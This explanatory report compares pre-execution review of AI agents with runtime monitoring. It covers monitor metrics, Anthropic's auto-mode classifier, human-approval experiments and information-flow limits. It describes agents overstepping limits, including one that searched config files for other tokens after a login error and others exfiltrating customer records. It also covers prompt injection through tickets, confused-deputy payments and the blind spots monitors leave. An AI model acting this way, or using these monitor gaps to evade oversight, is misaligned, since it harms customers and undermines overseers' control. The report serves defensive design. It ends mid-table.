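# Moving AI agent oversight from review before execution to monitoring at runtime

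## Review before an agent acts and monitoring while it runs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a window for typed commands), a browser or a database. A tool call is a request to run a command or use an outside service. A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Because agents act on real systems, a bad tool call can delete records or send private data to a stranger before anybody notices.

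Organisations oversee AI agents in two ways. Pre-execution review is any judgement that a person or a static analysis (a program that inspects code without running it) makes before the agent's action, code or tool runs, and it includes testing before deployment. Runtime monitoring is automated observation of what an agent does during a run, with the power to raise an alarm or intervene. Organisations have begun to cut back review and rely more on monitoring. How safe this is depends on how good the monitoring is and whether they cut back review before or after they start relying more on monitoring.

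### One request, followed through

Suppose someone in a company's billing team types "find why this customer's invoice failed and fix it". The agent might make these tool calls:

1. Read the support ticket.
2. Look up the account and the failed invoice in the billing database.
3. Fetch the error log from an outside payment service, which shows that the tax code on the account is out of date.
4. Write a short script that corrects the code, and run it on the database.
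5. Reissue the invoice.
6. Email the customer.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model chooses each step as it goes rather than following a fixed sequence, so the same agent may take a different route the next time it does the same task. They also say that routes range from a handful of steps to thousands.

Several things could go wrong here. The ticket is text from outside the company, and it may contain planted instructions that the agent then follows (a prompt injection). The script might change every account with the old tax code instead of one. The email might quote another customer's details, which would be exfiltration, moving data somewhere the rules forbid. If the database rejected the update, the agent might look for a more powerful password. That would be privilege escalation, gaining or using more access than the organisation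 granted to the user or for the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, describes a real case in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

### Three forms of review

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one tool call before it runs. In the invoice run, prompts would naturally come before the script, the reissue and the email. Designers choose how many prompts to include. Claude Code's original default was to require approval for every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is more sparing. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets read-only operations proceed, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and reserves stricter approval for payments,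 deletions and messages to outsiders. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) would also stop the agent when it behaves unusually. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median.

The information a reviewer sees matters as much as the number of prompts. A person who sees only the name of the billing script can't judge whether to approve it, but could decide sensibly if told that it will change 4,000 accounts. AWS lists showing reviewers a proposed action without the reasoning, data sources or likely consequences as a common mistake. It also warns about standing grants, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later calls that match it run without a prompt. The reviewer then exercises judgement when granting permission rather than before each action. If the billing clerk clicks "always allow" for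 any script on the database, later scripts will run without human review, whatever the settings page shows.

Static review means inspecting code, tool descriptions and permissions without running them. For the invoice agent, a reviewer would check whether the payment-service connector comes from a trusted supplier, and whether the agent's database account can write to tables it doesn't need. Software can do part of this. Kaptein and colleagues propose a check at registration that rejects an agent if it has no recorded owner or purpose, or if its definition no longer matches a cryptographic fingerprint taken when it was approved.

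A list of allowed tools blocks actions while the agent runs, but such permissions still belong to static review, because somebody chose them beforehand and the list takes no account of what the agent has done since. That choice can become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical similar to the invoice example. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its support-ticket agent without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on its stored authorisations, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking authorisation again on each request would have given the organisation a chance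 to stop the attack.

Testing before deployment means running the agent on trial tasks, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot reach real systems. Testing counts as review, even though the agent runs, because the agent is judged before it handles a real invoice. IMDA suggests testing whether the agent finishes the task, follows company procedure (including asking for approval when it should), calls the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors. It recommends many repetitions, since an agent's behaviour varies from run to run and the rare behaviours may be the harmful ones.

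A test suite covers only what its designers thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

### Two forms of monitoring

An inline monitor is a runtime monitor that can block a tool call before it takes effect. It sits between the agent and its tools. Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, is the best-documented example, and Anthropic describes how it sorts calls:

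- File reads and searches go straight through, because they change nothing.
- Edits inside the project folder go through too, because a developer can inspect and undo them in version control.
- Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each one.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow a call. It also withholds the results of earlier calls, because planted instructions would appear there. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no pass, and only the calls it flags get a slower pass with reasoning. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks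 a person. If there is nobody to ask, the run ends.

An inline monitor acts before the call takes effect, but it counts as runtime monitoring because it judges the call in the context of a live run. An update to 4,000 accounts might be appropriate after a request to correct the tax code everywhere, but it is not appropriate after a request about one customer's invoice. A permission list would treat both updates the same way.

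Papers differ on where review ends and monitoring begins. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) classifies checks on proposed tool calls as "pre-execution guardrails" and uses "runtime monitors" only for tools that track information flow and changes of state. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which observes and analyses a run, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. The usage here follows Kaptein and colleagues, who distinguish evaluation before each step from evaluation after it, both during operation.

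An after-the-fact monitor checks the record once actions have taken effect. It could detect that the script touched 4,000 accounts, or that the email went to an address not on file. It cannot take the email back, but it may stop the agent's next action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from the expected pattern. It also recommends that experts read a regular sample of runs. IMDA would leave minor alerts for a scheduled review, halt the agent on serious ones until a person has looked, and terminate it in a catastrophe.

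Many products sold as "observability" fall short of this. They collect logs and traces for later inspection, which, as *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes, does not directly influence the run. A log that no person or program reads is not monitoring in the sense used here. Some companies that rent their agent from a supplier have little choice, because they may receive the logs but no way to intercept calls.

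Some designs fall in between, such as *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which places its check just before the agent's final reply, when the monitor can consider the whole run at once. This protects the person reading the reply, but it monitors changes to the billing database only after the fact, because the script has already run.

### Measuring a monitor

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works, and a hypothetical week of invoice runs illustrates them. The agents make 10,020 tool calls, 20 of which are harmful.

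*Coverage* is the share of agent activity that a monitor sees. In an example with 80% coverage, the monitor sees 8,000 harmless calls and 16 harmful ones.

A check's *miss rate* is the share of the harmful actions it examines that it fails to flag. If the monitor examines 16 harmful actions and flags 12, its miss rate is 4/16, or 25%.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that a check flags. With 40 false alarms among the 8,000 harmless calls, it is 0.5%.

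*Time to respond* is the delay between a harmful action and when a person or system stops the run. If the agent makes a call every 15 seconds and an alarm takes ten minutes to stop the run, 40 more calls go out first. An inline monitor that blocks the harmful call has no such delay, but it adds a short wait to every call it checks. These waits accumulate over the dozens or hundreds of calls in a long task.

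The share of harmful calls that the monitor flags is coverage × (1 − miss rate), here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Eight of the 20 harmful calls therefore go unflagged, four because the monitor misclassified them and four because it did not check them. A supplier who quotes only the miss rate leaves out half of these failures. The formula also assumes that harmful calls are no more likely than others to fall outside the monitor's coverage, which may be optimistic. When a user switches to auto mode, Anthropic suspends any standing rule known to allow arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the commands most able to do damage bypass the classifier. Coverage can also fail when records are missing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, found in its report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need for monitoring.

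Even a 0.5% false alarm rate can make most alarms false, because harmless calls are far more common than harmful ones. In the example, only 12 of the monitor's 52 alarms were real. Designers can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. In Anthropic's March 2026 measurements, the quick first pass alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%, though the harmful sample had only 52 actions.

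### Why organisations are changing over

Approval prompts suit short tasks with a person at the keyboard. OpenAI now describes runs that last hours, days or even weeks, and an agent that needs approval for each command will spend much of that time waiting. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access. With auto mode, that work runs uninterrupted, and so do unattended jobs such as compiling daily notes.

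One employee can also run several agents at once, and some agents hand parts of a task to others. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a fleet of agents produces more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

Users may not read approval prompts. They approve nearly all of them, and paid testers in an Anthropic experiment let most dangerous commands through. If an organisation's users already approve prompts by reflex, removing them reduces protection less than its written policy would suggest.

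Madhulika Srikumar of Partnership on AI argues that constraints set in advance presuppose that someone can predict the failure, and in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* presents monitoring as the protection against failures that nobody predicted. This is a good reason to add monitoring but a weaker reason to drop review. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a necessary layer but denies that it can substitute for the evidence from earlier validation.

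### Three possible orders

An organisation that wants fewer approval prompts and more monitoring can get there in three ways.

An organization can **remove review first**. For example, the billing team might get tired of clicking through the prompts and turn them off before the monitoring project has a budget. Until monitoring starts, only the agent's permissions and earlier testing protect the database from a bad script. Individual users can also do this without their employer deciding to. Claude Code has long had a setting that skips every permission prompt and puts nothing in their place.

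An organisation can **replace review with monitoring in one step**. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a change for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. The classifier replaced the prompts for users who had not chosen another default. Anthropic had offered auto mode as an option since March and tested it over several months. An organisation that makes this swap can therefore start with a tested monitor, but it relies on results from elsewhere, perhaps from quite different work.

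Or the organisation can **run both for a time**. The billing clerk still approves the script and the email, while the monitor separately assesses the same calls. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar approach, in which access and autonomy grow in phases under human oversight and can be rolled back after failures. Running both is the slowest of the three options, and the clerk still gets tired of prompts, but the organisation can compare the clerk's decisions with the monitor's on its own work. Some of the 52 harmful actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the agent's request, and a company that has already switched off its prompts no longer collects such refusals.

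## Why some harms cannot be seen before execution

Before the invoice agent goes live, a reviewer can work out what it could do by reading its instructions, the code of its tools and the permissions on its database account. What it will do on a particular day also depends on inputs that do not exist yet, such as that day's support tickets.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's choice of its next action as

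*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where *f* is the language model, *p* the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the actions and results so far, and *M*ₜ the agent's stored memory. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the action from a range of possible ones, so the same inputs can lead to different calls. At review, nobody knows *p*, and *Tr* is empty, so the choices of tools, arguments and order are all still to come.

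Static analysis has limits even for ordinary programs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that no static analysis can decide, for every program, whether it will ever perform some forbidden operation. Such an analysis would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. An analyst can stay safe by rejecting every program the analysis cannot clear, but this also rejects some harmless programs. For agents, the bigger obstacle is probably missing information, such as what a customer will write next week, which a reviewer could not learn even with unlimited computing power.

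*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the randomness of language models rules out the formal guarantees available for ordinary software. This is fair as a claim about the model's choices, but a reviewer can still guarantee some things about its surroundings. For example, an agent with no network access and no means of sending messages cannot email anybody, whatever the model chooses.

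### A customer record leaves the company

The invoice agent does need to send messages. Suppose its permissions let it read tickets, look up accounts and email outside addresses, because customers are outside the company. One run goes like this:

1. The agent opens a ticket about a failed invoice. Near the end, the ticket asks for the full account record to go to "our accountant", at an address the company has never dealt with.
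2. The agent looks up the account. The database returns the customer's name, home address, bank details and payment history.
3. The agent emails all of it to the accountant's address.

An agent can exfiltrate account data by looking it up and emailing it, even if each call is within its permissions. A reviewer could notice before execution that the lookup's output can end up in an email. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of inspection. Its program compares the type of data each tool returns with the type that other tools accept, and a language model then discards pairs that make no sense together, leaving a map of possible flows. But the agent needs the same flow from lookup to email to tell a customer that their invoice is fixed, so the reviewer cannot remove it without stopping that work.

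The leak doesn't need an attacker either. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent sends the whole transaction record, card number included. They define over-exposed data as

data sent − (data the user meant to send ∪ data the task needs)

counting only data that the agent retrieved from the user's sources. Both sets in the brackets depend on the request. Had the user asked the agent to send the auditor the complete record, the identical email would have been correct.

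Lin and colleagues had to run agents to find out whether they really over-shared, using prompts written to drive them down each path on the map. A panel of language models judged that five existing agents sent too much data in 759 of the 2,337 tests they completed. The prompts targeted risky paths, so this rate is not an estimate of how often agents leak in daily use. The results do show that testing can find leaks that a map of tools shows only as possible. Even after a test reveals that a path sometimes leaks, an organisation still doesn't know which future runs will leak.

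The reading and the sending can also happen in separate agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent on Android phones, where one app can read a mail password, another can reach the internet, and together they leak it. A reviewer who examined each app's permissions separately could easily approve both.

### The confused deputy

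Privilege escalation can happen without anyone stealing a password. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, on a commercial computer service. The operators let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the output there and destroyed the billing information.

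Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not specify which authority it was using for each file. Such a program is called a confused deputy.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces the same failure through a group of agents:

1. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The job requires only permission to read.
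2. The agent opens a message from an untrusted sender.
3. The message contains a request for a payment.
4. The coordinating agent hands the request to a finance agent, but does not hand on the restriction to reading.
5. The finance agent holds a valid credential for the payment system, so the payment tool pays.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity. It has no way to tell that the instruction came from an email rather than from the user.

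An insider can get the same result by asking the agent. If a clerk who may view refunds but not issue them tells the agent to refund a customer, and the agent does so through its own account, the clerk has in effect gained the agent's access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, since models generally do not learn to question the authority behind an instruction. Audit logs may not help much afterwards. According to TechInformed's account of the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the logs may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

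Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the permission, so a review of the original code would not have found the error. To find it later, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there.

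Many agents have a similar gap today. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates choosing which tools an agent gets from deciding whether to allow one call with its actual values. The paper audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose the tools, but none, by default, checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. A payout to a thief's account would go through if the account number had the right format. Developers can add a check, for example by listing approved accounts and having a program compare every payout with the list. People then make the policy before execution, and software applies it to values that appear only during the run.

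Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly than this report does. They count any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request, so opening one unnecessary file to be thorough would qualify. They concede that this set is usually unknown in advance. A reviewer can limit the agent's access, but the limit has to be wide enough for every task the agent might receive, and most tasks need much less.

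### A rule with memory

To prevent the customer record from leaking, a check must keep track of what has already happened, which a permission list doesn't do. *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by Fred Schneider, gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. For the invoice agent, the rule could be that it may not call an outside destination after reading a secret. A monitor can apply this rule with two states, one for before the agent has read a secret and one for after.

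| Current state | Agent reads a customer record | Agent calls an inside destination | Agent calls an outside destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow, and switch to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Allow | Block |

Here is the rule applied to the leak and to a harmless run.

| Step | Harmful run | Result | Harmless run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket | Allowed; no secret read | Check the payment service's public status page | Allowed; no secret read |
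| 2 | Look up the account | Allowed; secret read | Look up the account | Allowed; secret read |
| 3 | Email the record to the "accountant" | Blocked | Add a note to the internal ticket | Allowed; secret read |

The monitor needs to record only whether the agent has read a secret. The email call doesn't contain that information, and the monitor would have allowed the same call before the agent read the secret. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, that harmful sequences are rarely visible in any single call. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it.

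This rule would also stop the successful invoice repair described earlier. In that repair, the agent looks up the account and then fetches an error log from an outside payment service, so the monitor would block it at the third step. If the agent fetched the log first, the monitor would block the closing email to the customer instead. The company could narrow the definition of a secret to bank details, or make an exception for the customer's own email address. The exception works only if the monitor can distinguish an address in the company's records from one that somebody typed into a ticket.

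### Where a value came from

Data provenance is a record of where a value came from and who authorised its use. With it, a monitor can distinguish two emails that come from the same sequence of tools:

| | Email to the customer | Email to the "accountant" |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the address | Billing database | Text of the ticket |
| Content | Invoice number and amount | Bank details and full payment history |
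| Authority to send it | The employee who asked for the repair | None that the company has confirmed |

The accountant may be genuine, and the customer may want the record sent. The provenance record can't show whether either is true, but it gives the monitor a good reason to stop the call and ask a person.

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build a monitor around this distinction. In one of their examples, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is the server's password for outside services. They argue that permission to read a value does not imply permission to transmit it.

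Their system labels material with its source as it enters the run. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, the system compares the outgoing text with fragments of the labelled material. Separately, it accepts an approval only if it comes from the operator's settings or from an authentic approval event in the software that runs the agent, so writing in a document that the manager has agreed has no effect. An approval for a particular call applies only to that call's exact values, expires, and can be used a limited number of times. If the clerk approves a refund of £40 to one account, the agent cannot use that approval for £400 or for another account.

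This kind of tracking is harder in a language model than in ordinary software. A conventional program copies a value from one variable to another, and a tool can follow the copy. A language model takes the ticket, the database record and the user's request as one body of text and produces new text. Siu and colleagues list the information a perfect check would need, including which inputs caused an action and where those inputs came from. They present these requirements as theoretical because software has to infer that information from the workings of a neural network.

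Comparing fragments of text is an approximation that can lose track of data the agent rewords and can flag legitimate reuse. Zhang and colleagues' system denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. The provenance record also has to be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues found that provenance helped a monitor separate harmful from harmless runs, but only if outsiders could not influence the record.

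### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider asked which policies any monitor could enforce if it had only the steps of a single run and could stop the program before a bad step. The policy has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run separately. The system complies if every one of its runs complies.
- A run that has broken the policy cannot redeem itself later.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

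Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. The rule about outside calls is one. The agent violates it as soon as it tries to email the accountant after reading the record, and no later step can undo the violation.

The policy "the customer eventually gets a corrected invoice" fails the last condition, because however long the agent has run without sending the invoice, it might still send it next. "The customer gets a corrected invoice within 50 tool calls" is a safety property, and a monitor can prevent a violation by halting the run in time. The customer would still have no invoice, because halting an agent can prevent a bad action but can't make the agent do what the customer needs.

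The condition about redemption is a problem for tasks that pass through a bad intermediate state. If a script transfers money by debiting one account and then crediting another, the books do not balance between the two steps. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to forbid that intermediate state. A monitor that can delay actions can enforce somewhat more, for instance by releasing the debit and credit together.

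Information flow fails the condition that each run can be judged separately. Suppose the invoice agent ends every job by posting a short notice on a public status page. It writes "processed" for most customers and "completed" for customers in debt. Neither notice contains a customer's data, but someone who knew the pattern could tell who was in debt. A monitor looking at one run would find nothing wrong, because the leak lies in how the notices differ between runs.

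*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a policy on sets of runs. Its main example is noninterference, which requires that removing all secret inputs would not change anything a public observer sees. To check this for a run that involved a debtor, a monitor would need to know what the agent would have posted if there had been no debt, but that run never took place. The same paper defines the simpler rule "no network write after reading a file" as a property of single runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) surveys methods that compare several runs, including methods for monitoring. With agents, such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of the secret from the model's randomness.

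In practice, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prohibits the leak along with some harmless behaviour. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. The two-state rule would block the public notice in every run where the agent had read a customer's record, whichever word it used. The false alarm on the ordinary invoice repair is one consequence of the monitor's inability to compare runs.

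### What review catches earlier

Some dangers exist before the agent starts, such as unneeded database access, a connector with a known flaw, or a password left in a configuration file. Fixing one of these protects every later run, while a monitor can react only when a run uses it. Excess access seems to be common. O'Reilly cites a January 2026 survey by the security company CyberArk in which 91% of 500 US security practitioners reported that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

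Hamlen and colleagues give two engineering arguments for static checks: they do not slow the program, and they find problems before there is anything to undo. Monitors are still more powerful in theory, because a monitor could run the same static analysis when the program loads and then continue watching. But this result assumes that the monitor and the static analysis have the same information, and Hamlen and colleagues point out that when they don't, each may catch things the other can't. If a payment connector secretly copied every invoice to a third party, a reviewer with the source code could find the line that does it, while a monitor placed between the agent and its tools would see a normal request and reply. The theoretical result is therefore a poor reason to drop code review.

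Changing the program in advance can also prevent leaks that no single-run monitor can detect. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a file whose existence must stay secret. A monitor cannot enforce this, because that would require information about how the program would have behaved without the file. An engineer can, by rewriting the program to omit the file from directory listings. The billing company could likewise replace the account lookup with one that returns only the invoice, the tax code and the email address. The agent then cannot reveal a debt or a bank account number through this tool, even by its choice of words. Hardy also favoured a design change for the confused deputy, in which users would give the compiler a token that both identified a file and authorised writing to it, so it would always be clear whose authority applied.

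### Harms that a monitor cannot repair

Schneider's results assume that the monitor receives a complete record of the relevant steps, is protected from tampering by the program, and can stop the program. His rule about sending messages works only if somebody has identified every way of sending one, and he warns that some may be buried deep in the system. For the invoice agent, the email tool is the obvious channel, but a shell command can also move data to another machine. Finding these channels is largely a job for static review, so a company that cuts its review of tools also weakens the definitions of sending that its monitor depends on. Even a good list of channels may prove incomplete when the agent runs. Zhang and colleagues note that a monitor may see a proposed call but miss effects of the programs or remote services that the call starts.

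A runtime monitor can also detect an attack too late. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed one collection of successful recorded attacks, a rule first fired at the final harmful call in about 18% of cases. An inline monitor could still block that call, but an after-the-fact monitor could not. Blocking the last call also does not reverse the earlier ones. If the agent has already changed 4,000 tax codes when the monitor stops it from reissuing invoices, somebody has to restore the old codes from a backup, if one exists.

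*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent is shut down. It also recommends that permission changes interrupt agents in the middle of a task. Otherwise, a finance agent that checked its permissions only at the start may keep making payments after the company withdraws the coordinating agent's access to them.

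## Experiments on human approval and static checks

An approval prompt protects the billing database only if the person reading it rejects bad calls. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people reject such calls.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

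| | Commands blocked | Commands let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | 937 (89%) | 116 | 11% |

Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the set-up resembles ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have recognised the danger but approved anyway because they assumed that a test environment was safe. Both would make people look worse than they are. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a script that quietly changes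 4,000 accounts might be harder to spot.

Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, part of the fall is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, in which a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not refuse everything, since its false-alarm rate was 0.4% in the company's separate March test.

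Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement of a product change. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check whether the selection favoured the dangers the classifier was built to recognise. Even so, if people in ordinary work caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

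### Better prompts and fewer prompts

Other researchers have found much higher human catch rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file's name doesn't reveal the problem.

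Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
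| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganised the facts, may have had no effect. After statistical adjustment, its estimated effect on unsafe approvals ranged from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people saw each kind of prompt, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

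Using the better prompt on every call in the hypothetical week of 10,000 harmless and 20 harmful calls would stop about 15 harmful calls instead of nine. But reviewers would spend roughly 92 hours on prompts instead of 45, and would refuse about 1,400 harmless calls instead of about 830. In practice they would probably refuse fewer calls of both kinds, because the volunteers saw a harmful request half the time and had good reason to be suspicious.

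An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They also allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.
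- A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model let the other eight actions through. The ten included all seven that went too far, and people blocked 53.9% of those.
- A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked 39.6%.

Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not visibly make people more careful, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. The standing rules did little because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

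Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged each action by its likely consequences, while the experiment scored their decisions by whether the task called for the action.

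### When judging is not the main job

People notice less when they are busy with something else. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Of the people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, compared with 20% of those who had a reminder beside every reply and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the differences between warnings are uncertain. Participants had no specific action to approve, so the experiment measured whether they noticed a problem, not whether they would have refused a harmful action.

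Reviewing an agent's code is a different task from approving its actions, but the results are similar. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers use a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the supplied checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

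A visible failure made programmers careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous piece of code had failed its checks, but one of 11 when a correct piece came in between. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions, in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out.

Human catch rates in these experiments range from 9% to 76%. The high rates come from Hossain and Yan, whose participants only had to judge requests, many of them bad, and the low rates from Li and Anthropic, whose participants were trying to finish another task. A billing clerk who handles approval prompts between other jobs is probably closer to the second group. The experiments also used different kinds of harm, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

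Evidence from outside the laboratory fits with fatigue but doesn't prove it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality.

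An organisation also cannot infer much about how its staff treat approval prompts from how carefully they review code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

### Scanners for agent skills

Static scanners avoid this problem because software doesn't get tired. Many of them inspect agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Users download skills from public hubs, some of which scan submissions for malicious skills.

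The measured error rates vary widely. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tests its own scanner, SkillFortify. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares six scanners, including one from Cisco that *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) also tests. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains text classifiers on one set of skill collections and tests them on others.

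| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
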